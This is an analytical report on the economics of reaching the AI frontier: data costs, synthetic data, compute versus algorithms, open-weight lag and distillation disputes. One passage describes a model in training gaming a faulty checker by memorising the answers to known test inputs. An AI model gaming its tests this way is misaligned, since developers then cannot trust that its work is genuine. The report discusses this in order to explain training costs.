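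Copyright claims cost the early developers money too. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so a newcomer could avoid this cost by buying its books.

The settlement also shows why nobody could afford to license all the text for a frontier model at book prices. At 100,000 tokens each, half a million books contain 50 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what the reference run needs. At $3,000 a book, the run's 58 trillion tokens would cost $1.7 trillion. Paying people to write new text would also cost too much. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars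 in wages.

Large technology companies could also train on their users' posts and messages. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, most of which outsiders can't access. But training on private messages would be a serious breach of privacy, and the text is probably lower in quality than ordinary web text. Meta owns a large share of this data but was still outside the six-month window in September 2026.

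### Experts and reinforcement-learning environments

A reinforcement-learning environment supplies tasks and a way to score attempts at them. It might be a copy of an online shop where an agent has to return a faulty lamp and a program checks whether the right refund appears in the shop's records. Building one takes a lot of routine programming, so developers have outsourced much of the work, according to SemiAnalysis.

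Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That is about a quarter of the $4.1 billion Anthropic spent on R&D compute in 2025, and a smaller share of its compute budget for 2026.

Spending on human experts seems to follow the same pattern. Scale AI, then one of the largest suppliers of human-made training data, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024 from all its customers. That is less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI alone spent on R&D compute that year. Meta has since absorbed most of Scale AI, so a supplier that serves every developer may not always do so.

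The cost of data could rise towards the cost of compute. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a developer spends $2,400 on compute for a single task if it uses the task in five training runs. In each run, the model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, which cost $480 at $15 per million tokens. Mechanize argues that spending this much on compute for a badly made task would be wasteful, so developers should pay well for good ones.

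Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if developers believe this. The price per token it uses is close to what customers pay, and a developer's own cost could easily be a third of that. A discussion on Redwood Research's blog includes a lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 for a hard programming task, and a reply that this is ten to a hundred times too low. The argument that data and compute are complements holds at any of these prices, because a bad task wastes whatever the developer spends on it.

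At $2,400 per task, a newcomer could buy about 400,000 tasks for $1 billion, which is a tenth of the minimum budget for working at the American leaders' scale. MiniMax and Z.ai, which each spent a little over $300 million in the periods covered by their accounts, could not afford that. Smaller companies have to make most of their tasks themselves or use free ones.

### How synthetic data works

The simplest way to make more pretraining data is to have a model rewrite existing text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrites each web page as a Wikipedia-style article, and the training data includes both versions. The articles contain no new facts, but they may still help because they are clearer than the originals and because a model that sees a fact in several wordings is less likely to memorise one particular sentence instead of learning the fact.

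In the largest controlled study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The best mixtures were about one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text. At the larger data budgets, models trained on these mixtures reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than those trained on web text alone. Used alone, rewritten text was no better than web text, and textbooks that a model wrote from scratch were clearly worse.

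A newcomer should expect less than the full 5 to 10 times. Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web text, so part of the gain probably came from cleaning up bad pages, which developers already do by filtering. Larger models also benefited less from a high share of synthetic text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) used a harder test, comparing its rewritten data with the best rival synthetic dataset. Models trained on the *BeyondWeb* data scored higher on average, by 3.1 percentage points at 1 billion parameters, 2.0 at 3 billion and 2.6 at 8 billion.

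Rewriting text takes little compute, partly because a small model can do it. Kang and colleagues found that generators larger than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably produce better data. Suppose a third of the 335 trillion tokens in the most demanding design were rewritten text. A model of 8 billion parameters uses about 16 billion operations to write a token, so writing those 112 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 0.2% of the reference run. Generation uses chips inefficiently and the model also has to read the originals, but rewriting would still take only about 1% of the run's chip-hours.

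A small developer can even buy a finished pretraining dataset. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a model whose pretraining data came entirely from another company, DatologyAI. The dataset had 20 trillion tokens, more than 8 trillion of them synthetic, and the developers used 17 trillion. That is half as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, but the model used only about a seventh as much compute as V4-Pro and less than a seven-hundredth as much as the reference run.

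Translation also produces new text from old. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) translated 155 million English documents into 36 languages and released about 4.8 trillion tokens for free. Translation is most useful for languages with little original text.

In mathematics and programming, a developer can produce data that is better than the model's usual work. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and the developer trains on the correct ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

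1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. On average it needs 100 attempts for each correct solution, which would cost $750 at Mechanize's prices. Training on these solutions makes the model succeed more often and lets it solve harder problems. The method fails if the model never succeeds, because there are no correct solutions to train on.

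Self-play removes the need for someone to supply problems of the right difficulty. AlphaZero, a 2017 system from Google DeepMind, learned board games by playing against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. The rules of each game determined who had won, but few kinds of office work have rules that clear.

### Model collapse

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published a result in *Nature* that made many people doubt synthetic data. They trained a language model on human text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output for several generations. The later models became steadily worse, an effect the researchers called model collapse.

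When models train on text written by earlier models, rare facts disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a thousand, and a model writes a thousand documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999^1000, or 37%. If that happens, neither the next model nor any later one can learn the fact. Errors also build up, because each model learns its predecessor's mistakes.

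The experiment was realistic only for a developer that threw away its human text. In another 2024 study, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained each generation of models either on new data alone or on the new data added to the old. Training on new data alone caused collapse, but models largely avoided it when the original human text stayed in the training data.

Kang and colleagues found no deterioration from rewritten text after one round of training, though mixtures with model-written textbooks showed some of the patterns that the theory predicts. The remaining concern is AI text that developers collect from the web by accident. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced pages partly for this reason. The first developers collected their text when the web contained much less AI text, but newcomers can get pages from that period from Common Crawl.

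### When compute can replace data

Some researchers hope that synthetic data will let developers make up for a shortage of data by spending more on compute. This largely works in mathematics and programming, where answers are inexpensive to check and a developer with more chips can make more attempts at harder problems. SemiAnalysis observed that reinforcement learning had worked best in these areas, and that OpenAI's o1 had improved most where a program could check the answers. Developers behind the leaders can also use this method. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in mathematics, programming and agent work by reinforcement learning, then combined what they had learned in V4-Pro.

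Developers still have to pay for more than compute, because someone has to write the problems and the checking programs. A model under training will exploit a faulty check. If a program only tests whether the code returns the right answers to ten known inputs, the model can learn to store those ten answers. Compute can only partly substitute for ordinary pretraining text, since repeating and rewriting text helps a developer get more use out of the facts it already has but can't supply missing ones.

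Compute helps least with tacit expertise, which people have but can't fully put into words. An experienced negotiator may know when to stop pushing without being able to give a rule for it. A developer can have experts write marking schemes for a model to apply, but the schemes will include only what the experts managed to write down. Using another model as the judge is cheaper, but the model being trained then learns the judge's mistakes. Generating more attempts doesn't fix this, because it only produces more answers that the judge wrongly scores highly.

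The developer then has to pay experts to judge the work itself. A professional who charges $100 an hour and spends 12 hours on a task costs $1,200, half of what Mechanize thinks the developer will spend on computation for that task. An organisation that can raise $10 billion a year can afford many such tasks. But it can't buy from a supplier the knowledge of which tasks will improve the model, which developers learn mostly by running experiments.

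## Measuring how much algorithms matter and how fast they spread

Such know-how keeps newcomers out only if the leading developers can keep it secret. In April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, argued in an internal memo that they couldn't. According to Fortune (2023), it circulated inside the company for about a month before it became public. Patel and Ahmad (2023) of SemiAnalysis published the memo as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, although they disagreed with it.

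After Meta's LLaMA model leaked in early March, people outside the large companies trained it to follow instructions and ran it on a laptop within weeks. One group spent $300 training a chatbot, Vicuna, from it. Many of these projects used LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added numbers instead of every parameter and costs about $100. Sernau concluded that Google had "no secret sauce". He also thought secrecy was futile, because researchers kept leaving for competitors and taking what they knew with them.

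Sernau wrongly expected small models that people could improve quickly to overtake very large ones. In September 2023, OpenAI was the only frontier developer on the ECI, and the leaders' compute has grown enormously since. Vicuna's $300 training cost did not include the pretraining that Meta had paid for. Vicuna also learned from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, so it relied on the product it was meant to compete with. But Sernau may have been right that no company's methods are much better than those its competitors can learn. That matters more than model size for whether new developers can enter.

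### How much of the progress compute explains

The most direct test of the "secret sauce" is by Mertens and colleagues, who studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score, corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer, which is 0 for a score of 50%, 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%. The term δ is the gain shared by all models released in the same period, so it measures the effect of methods that everyone has adopted. The term ν is a particular developer's advantage, or secret sauce. The term ε is the remainder, which is specific to each model.

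Ten times as much compute adds an estimated 0.79 (β) to the log-odds. A gain of δ from any other source is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β). Shared methods added 0.69 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. That is equivalent to 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute.

At the top of the range, compute mattered much more than this. The best model in the first period's data was Meta's Llama 2 70B. The best in the last period's was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used an estimated 5,000 times as much compute.

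| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Methods that all developers share | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

More compute alone would have produced the whole improvement. The last component is negative because GPT-4.5 used its compute poorly by OpenAI's standards. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

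Algorithms did far more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and shared methods and developers' own advantages contributed about equally. Nvidia and Microsoft were about 60 times as efficient as the baseline group of small developers, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient. Even after adjusting for developer and date, a model at the 10th percentile for efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

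These differences explain little about who reaches the frontier. Nvidia and Microsoft had the largest measured advantages, yet both were more than a year behind the frontier in September 2026. For the leading developers, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether they have very valuable proprietary techniques or none. The regression's coefficients put OpenAI at about 10 times the efficiency of a small developer, Anthropic at 9 times and xAI at 13 times. But OpenAI's 95% interval runs from about a fifth as efficient to more than 500 times as efficient, even if β is exactly right.

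### Problems with the 80% to 90% estimate

The comparison starts with Llama 2, which was behind the frontier. GPT-4 had come out four months earlier and was much better. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 26 times as much as Llama 2. If this estimate and the one for GPT-4.5 are both right, compute at the frontier grew by a factor of about 190 over the period, not 5,000.

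The figure for GPT-4.5, 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is also an outsider's guess. It is eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which came out later. If GPT-4.5 used only a tenth as much compute, compute would still account for most of the gain, 2.1 of the 2.5 points of log-odds. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures came from this source, and compute remained the main cause of progress. But that version leaves out important closed models, which makes it a weaker test of what happens at the frontier.

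The equation also assumes that extra compute helps small and large models equally. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger half of the major developers' models, β fell to 0.47, and the gain from shared methods was 0.80. By these estimates, shared methods helped as much as multiplying compute by about 50, rather than 7.5, and compute would explain about 70% of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. This sample has only 61 models. Errors in the compute figures also tend to push β down, so 70% may be too low.

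Some of the efficiency differences come from compute that other developers used. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that OpenAI's models had written. C does not include the compute that went into OpenAI's models, so Microsoft looks more efficient than it was.

The most serious omission is reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. Mertens and colleagues left all ten in their data out of the main analysis because they didn't know how much compute the models used when answering. With those ten included, progress depended less on compute, although compute was still the largest factor. Since OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, the top score on the ECI has risen more than twice as fast as it did for the older kind of model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate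 that the change improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. A new algorithm therefore caused one of the largest jumps of the period.

The choice of test seems to matter less. On a set of hard mathematics problems, 73% to 75% of frontier performance was attributed to compute, and shared methods were equivalent to using 11 times as much compute.

So compute was probably the largest cause of progress between 2023 and early 2025, but the estimate that it accounted for 80% to 90% is too precise and probably too high. Even an accurate estimate would not show how much compute limits entry, because compute varied by a factor of thousands across the models in this comparison, and competitors at any one time differ much less. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute is 0.79 points of log-odds behind, and a tenfold advantage in efficiency would close that gap.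 Compute can therefore explain most of the progress over several years without determining which of two well-funded companies is ahead.

### Whether good algorithms require compute

Algorithms and compute may also be less separate than the regression assumes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by removing improvements from a small language model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements made since the LSTM (an older design that reads text one token at a time) cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual savings would have given 21.7, because some of the improvements do the same job. The researchers then added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, and the total gain was still less than 100-fold. The earlier study *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a 22,000-fold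 gain for 2012 to 2023.

Most of the missing gain appears only when models use more compute. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute of typical notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. The estimated total algorithmic gain is 3,360-fold at that scale, but only about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and training text together account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

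The 352-fold figure could be far off, because it extrapolates well beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters. There is better evidence that the advantage grows with scale, since it was already growing within the range the researchers tested. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule are both public, so neither directly keeps anyone out of frontier development, but both make compute more valuable.

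However, inventing a method can take little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used for the paper that introduced each one. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 running at 40% of its rated speed could perform in 28 hours. About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with only eight H100s. Nine required almost no computation, because they do the same calculation more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a whole model. But one of these nine, ZeRO, which divides a model among many chips, still used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

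Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount rose 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, still only 0.3% of the chips needed to finish the reference run in three months. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in countries such as China. Five of the 17 DeepSeek-V3 innovations on his list came from DeepSeek itself, though developers probably cite their own work more readily than other people's.

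Barnett counted only published experiments, which he says leaves out failed attempts, most later tests at large scale, and the private work of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These omissions probably matter more than anything he counted, because developers spend much of their R&D compute finding out which ideas work. A researcher with eight H100s who has a good idea can't tell whether it will still help in a run a million times larger.

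Epoch AI points out that Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google, which had plenty of compute, though it accepts that these discoveries may not have needed so much. Algorithms therefore seem to be partly a product of compute. Small groups can invent new methods, but developers with more compute can test more of them and benefit more from the ones that work.

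### How far open-weight models lag

If methods stayed secret, capabilities would take years to spread. One measure of the actual delay is how long an open-weight model takes to match the best closed one, since anyone can then download the capability.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier on the ECI by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and later found a lag of four months for January to May 2026. For the newer estimate, it takes the best open-weight model available each day and finds the most recent date on which the best model anywhere was not significantly better. This test is generous to the open model. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score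 outright, the average lag rises to six months. The average gap of 8 points implies a similar lag, since the frontier takes almost seven months to gain 8 points at its current pace.

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. The lag matters for safety because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the simulated attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder. The most recent estimate, in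 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3.

| Capability | Period or date | Open-weight lag, months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, on the ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| General, on the ECI | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| Cyber | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 | AISI |
| Offensive cyber | 2026 | 5.7 | Lyptus Research, in The Decoder |
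| Cyber | July 2026 | 4–7 | AISI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 | Epoch AI |
| Cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |

The estimates don't show a clear trend. AISI's two figures suggest the lag is shrinking, and the MIT researcher Shayne Longpre told Fast Company Middle East that "the moat is shrinking". But the general lag on the ECI rose slightly, and the October figure for cyber is near the top of AISI's July range. The estimates come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little.

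The lag in cyber capability may also be about to grow. In April 2026, AISI saw one of the largest jumps it has recorded, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so if it lags by 6 to 7 months, it matches the frontier of January or February, before that jump. The lag will keep growing until an open-weight model matches the April models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

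In May 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this with the release ten weeks later of Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks. This doesn't refute Amodei's estimate, because a model can catch up in general ability and still lag in cyber. A lag of four to seven months is the best summary for 2026.

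### How methods reach competitors

Published papers are the oldest way for algorithms to spread, and they help every developer. The leading developers now publish less about their best models, but DeepSeek and other followers still describe theirs in detail. The leaders read those reports too, so publication speeds up progress without necessarily narrowing the gap between leaders and followers.

Competitors can sometimes reproduce an advance without knowing its details, because a successful product shows them which idea is worth pursuing. Epoch AI describes how a small academic group built RoseTTAFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, knowing only the broad design of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release, the group's system scored 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used about half the compute. Several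 developers also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's version, R1, used roughly a tenth of o1's compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

Researchers also take methods with them when they change jobs, as Sernau observed. This probably helps rich companies most. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A newcomer with $10 billion could match the American salaries, so they are unlikely to keep it out. It might still find it hard to hire a whole team that has trained a frontier model before.

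Theft is the hardest channel to measure. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. There is no good estimate of how much time stolen documents save. Stolen parameters would save far more time, because the thief could run the finished model immediately.

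When a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can legally obtain the finished model. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2 and got every improvement from further post-training. Since the weights of GLM-5.2 are public, another company could have started from the same point. That company could offer similar capabilities without paying for pretraining, but it would depend on Z.ai for the next pretrained model and would not count as a frontier developer under the rule that an organisation must pretrain its own model.

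None of these channels works instantly. Epoch AI points out that even if a competitor understood a new method on the day of its release, it would still need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leaders would move ahead in that time.

### Distillation and the dispute over it

Distillation lets a competitor learn from a model without knowing how its developer made it. In the original form, the smaller model learns from the probability that the stronger one gives to every possible next token, but a competitor normally sees only the text of the answers and has to train on that. A competitor can also have the stronger model score answers for reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek has been accused of doing with Claude, according to Just Security.

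In an example Epoch AI gives, DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba, using only about 4 billion tokens of R1's output. R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions. The distilled models scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters, 49.1% with 7 billion, and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. On the mathematics benchmark in the same comparison, distillation cut pretraining compute by a factor of more than a hundred, but such results overstate the benefit because distilled models often do worse on broader tests. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that, across a wide range of abilities, distillation cuts compute several-fold, but probably less than tenfold.

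The dispute began with accusations by American developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Just Security, MiniMax made over 13 million of those exchanges. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models.

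On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations in a joint advisory and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the companies accused. They said that since late 2024 the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (MeriTalk has the list). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports the agencies' statement that the Chinese government was probably aware of this. CyberScoop quotes their strongest claim, that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

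China's government rejected the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who had not read the reports, attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures. The ministry also described distillation as common practice and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models.

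Like the ministry, Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and widely used. It accuses the Chinese companies of using false accounts and breaking its terms and regional restrictions, which the ministry's defence of the general practice doesn't address. The number of frontier developers is affected by how much the companies' models benefited from distillation, not by whether the companies broke the rules.

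If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, the company collected about 130 billion tokens, more than 30 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. At $15 per million, those tokens would have cost about $2 million, a small fraction of the $142 million MiniMax spent on R&D compute in nine months. But 130 billion tokens is only 0.4% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. Distillation on this scale could greatly improve post-training, but it could not replace pretraining.

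The newsletter Interconnects argues that distillation contributed at most a relatively small part of Kimi K3's performance, because Moonshot came so close to the American leaders with far fewer resources. Moonshot's result shows that it is good at building models, but not how much longer it would have taken without Claude's outputs. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* similarly credits Z.ai's skill and its experience with this line of models, which dates from 2021. The American agencies have evidence of how much text the companies took, but that doesn't show how much the text improved their models. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data, but no developer has published such a test for a frontier model.

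The agencies probably exaggerate when they call distillation the core of the strategy. If copying answers were enough, MiniMax and Z.ai would not need to spend so much on experiments. A model that learns to act over many steps also needs reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Leading developers can also limit distillation by keeping their best models for internal use or for selected customers, as Anthropic has done with Mythos.

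### Calculating the lag from compute

The effects of compute and diffusion can be combined in a simple formula. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and a follower currently has 1/R as much. The leader was at the follower's level t years ago, when

g^t = R, so t = ln(R)/ln(g).

If the leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the follower has a tenth as much, the follower is ln(10)/ln(12) = 0.93 years behind, or about 11 months.

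The 12-fold rate is close to older estimates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites annual growth of 4.1-fold in the training compute of notable models and 2.83-fold in algorithmic efficiency, which multiply to 11.6-fold growth in effective compute. Its own estimate for algorithms is only 2.1-fold. More recently, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. If each dollar buys 30% more compute every year, their compute grows 3.9-fold and 5.2-fold. Multiplying OpenAI's rate by the lower estimate for algorithms gives 8.2-fold growth in effective compute, and multiplying Anthropic's by the higher one gives 14.7-fold.

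| Growth in the leader's effective compute per year | Lag with a third of it, months | Lag with a fifth, months | Lag with a tenth, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2-fold | 6.3 | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| 12-fold | 5.3 | 7.8 | 11.1 |
| 14.7-fold | 4.9 | 7.2 | 10.3 |

These lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. scaling01 distinguishes them from the time a follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which depends on how fast the follower grows. A follower that has a tenth of the leader's effective compute and grows only sixfold a year will need about 15 months.

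R must include differences in methods as well as chips. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and methods only a third as efficient has a thirtieth of its effective compute. At 12-fold annual growth, that puts it 16 months behind, compared with 11 if its methods were as efficient as the leader's. If distillation makes the follower three times as efficient as the leader, its lag falls to about six months. For a follower with so little compute, how fast methods spread can therefore determine whether it counts as a frontier developer.

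MiniMax and Z.ai provide a rough check on the formula. At the annual rates implied by their accounts, Anthropic spent about 22 times as much as MiniMax on R&D compute in 2025, and 11 times as much as Z.ai. With 12-fold annual growth and equal efficiency, MiniMax should be 15 months behind Anthropic and Z.ai 12. In September 2026, they lagged by 13 and 9 months on the ECI, as if each company got about one and a half times as much from its compute as Anthropic did. Copying may explain this modest advantage. The real advantage could be larger, because Chinese companies pay more for compute, and the comparison uses 2025 spending to explain 2026 scores.

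However, capabilities now rise faster than the growth rates in the table suggest. If 12-fold annual growth in effective compute used to add 6 points a year to the ECI, a tenfold difference is worth about 5.6 points. At the current pace of 14 points a year (Epoch AI), the frontier rises that much in less than five months. The short lags of the best open-weight models could therefore reflect faster progress that all developers share, rather than distillation. But with the current pace, the formula predicts lags of only six months for MiniMax and five for Z.ai, about half the actual ones. These two companies apparently gained less from the newer methods than the leaders did, as expected if those methods also work better with more compute.

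The formula also gives the effective compute a developer needs to stay within six months of the leader. Effective compute grows by a factor of √g in half a year, so a frontier developer needs at least 1/√g of what the leader has now. With the growth rates in the table, this is between 26% and 35%. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would have to be about three times as efficient as the leader, which distillation and good engineering might achieve. With a hundredth of the compute, it would have to be about 30 times as efficient, which is well beyond what Epoch AI thinks distillation can provide.

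## Checking the answer against companies that entered, fell behind or stayed out

If the formula for the lag is right, a company needs at least a quarter of the leader's effective compute to stay at the frontier, and good methods can make up for only part of a shortage of chips. Company histories offer a rough test, because companies with very different amounts of compute, data and know-how have tried to build the same kind of model.

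### Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic both started without a search engine, a social network or any other large source of user data. OpenAI started in 2015 and released its first GPT model in 2018. According to Korinek and Vipra, it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for compute, and Microsoft had provided almost $14 billion by November 2024. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so it started with people who had already built large language models. Anthropic briefly took first place on the LMSYS leaderboard in March 2024.

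Reaching the frontier cost far less in 2023 than it does now. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute that year, according to Epoch AI, about three times the estimated cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, an annual rate more than 90 times its 2023 spending. An equally talented group that left a leading laboratory today with $433 million could not expect to reach the frontier.

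Anthropic uses an enormous amount of compute now partly because reaching the frontier helped it attract investment and rent chips from both Amazon and Google. Its 2023 budget is better evidence of what entry required at the time.

### Google and Meta

Google had plenty of data, compute and algorithms in 2023 and was still late. Its researchers had invented the Transformer, it owned more AI chips than anyone else, and it had built a chatbot model, LaMDA, by 2021 but kept it internal. Korinek and Vipra write that the rapid rise of language models surprised both of Google's then-separate AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. PaLM 2 scored 11 points below GPT-4 on the ECI. By November 2024, Google's best model was second on the LMSYS leaderboard, and in late October 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index. Google's priorities and organisation are therefore the most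 likely cause of the delay.

Meta's case is similar but more recent. In January 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced plans to have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj valued these at roughly $10 billion in *Old Moats for New Models*. OpenAI ended that year with about 400,000 H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate. Meta needed many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show users, but it was not short of compute, and billions of people used its products. Yet in September 2025, it was outside the six-month window.

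Later that year, Zuckerberg offered leading researchers enormous pay and promised Meta's new laboratory as much compute as anyone in the industry had. Meta also signed large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. It released its first frontier-class model in a year in April 2026, and by late November its best model was only 9 points behind Anthropic's on Artificial Analysis' work tasks.

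User data can't explain this recovery, because Meta had it all along. The new researchers are a more plausible explanation, but the laboratory got more compute at the same time, so we can't separate the two effects.

### xAI and the Colossus 1 rental

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023. Its Grok-2 model came out 17 months later and was third on the LMSYS leaderboard in November 2024. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. The ranking slightly overstated Grok-2's strength, because it was only four points ahead of Anthropic's model, which gave it a 50.6% chance of winning a comparison between the two. Still, xAI had quickly caught up with much older laboratories. It rented chips from Oracle at first, and in 2024 it built its own data centre, Colossus 1, in Memphis in 122 days. It also had access to posts on X, Musk's social network.

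In May 2026, xAI, by then part of SpaceX, rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Epoch AI puts its computing capacity at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of xAI's total at the end of 2025. The price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for Colossus 1 and some capacity at its successor, Colossus 2, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026).

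The two companies have since expanded the deal. It is now worth up to $120.5 billion, according to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in 凤凰网's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026). Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, when it should have all the capacity. Google pays SpaceX another $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips. Together, the two contracts are worth about $48 billion a year.

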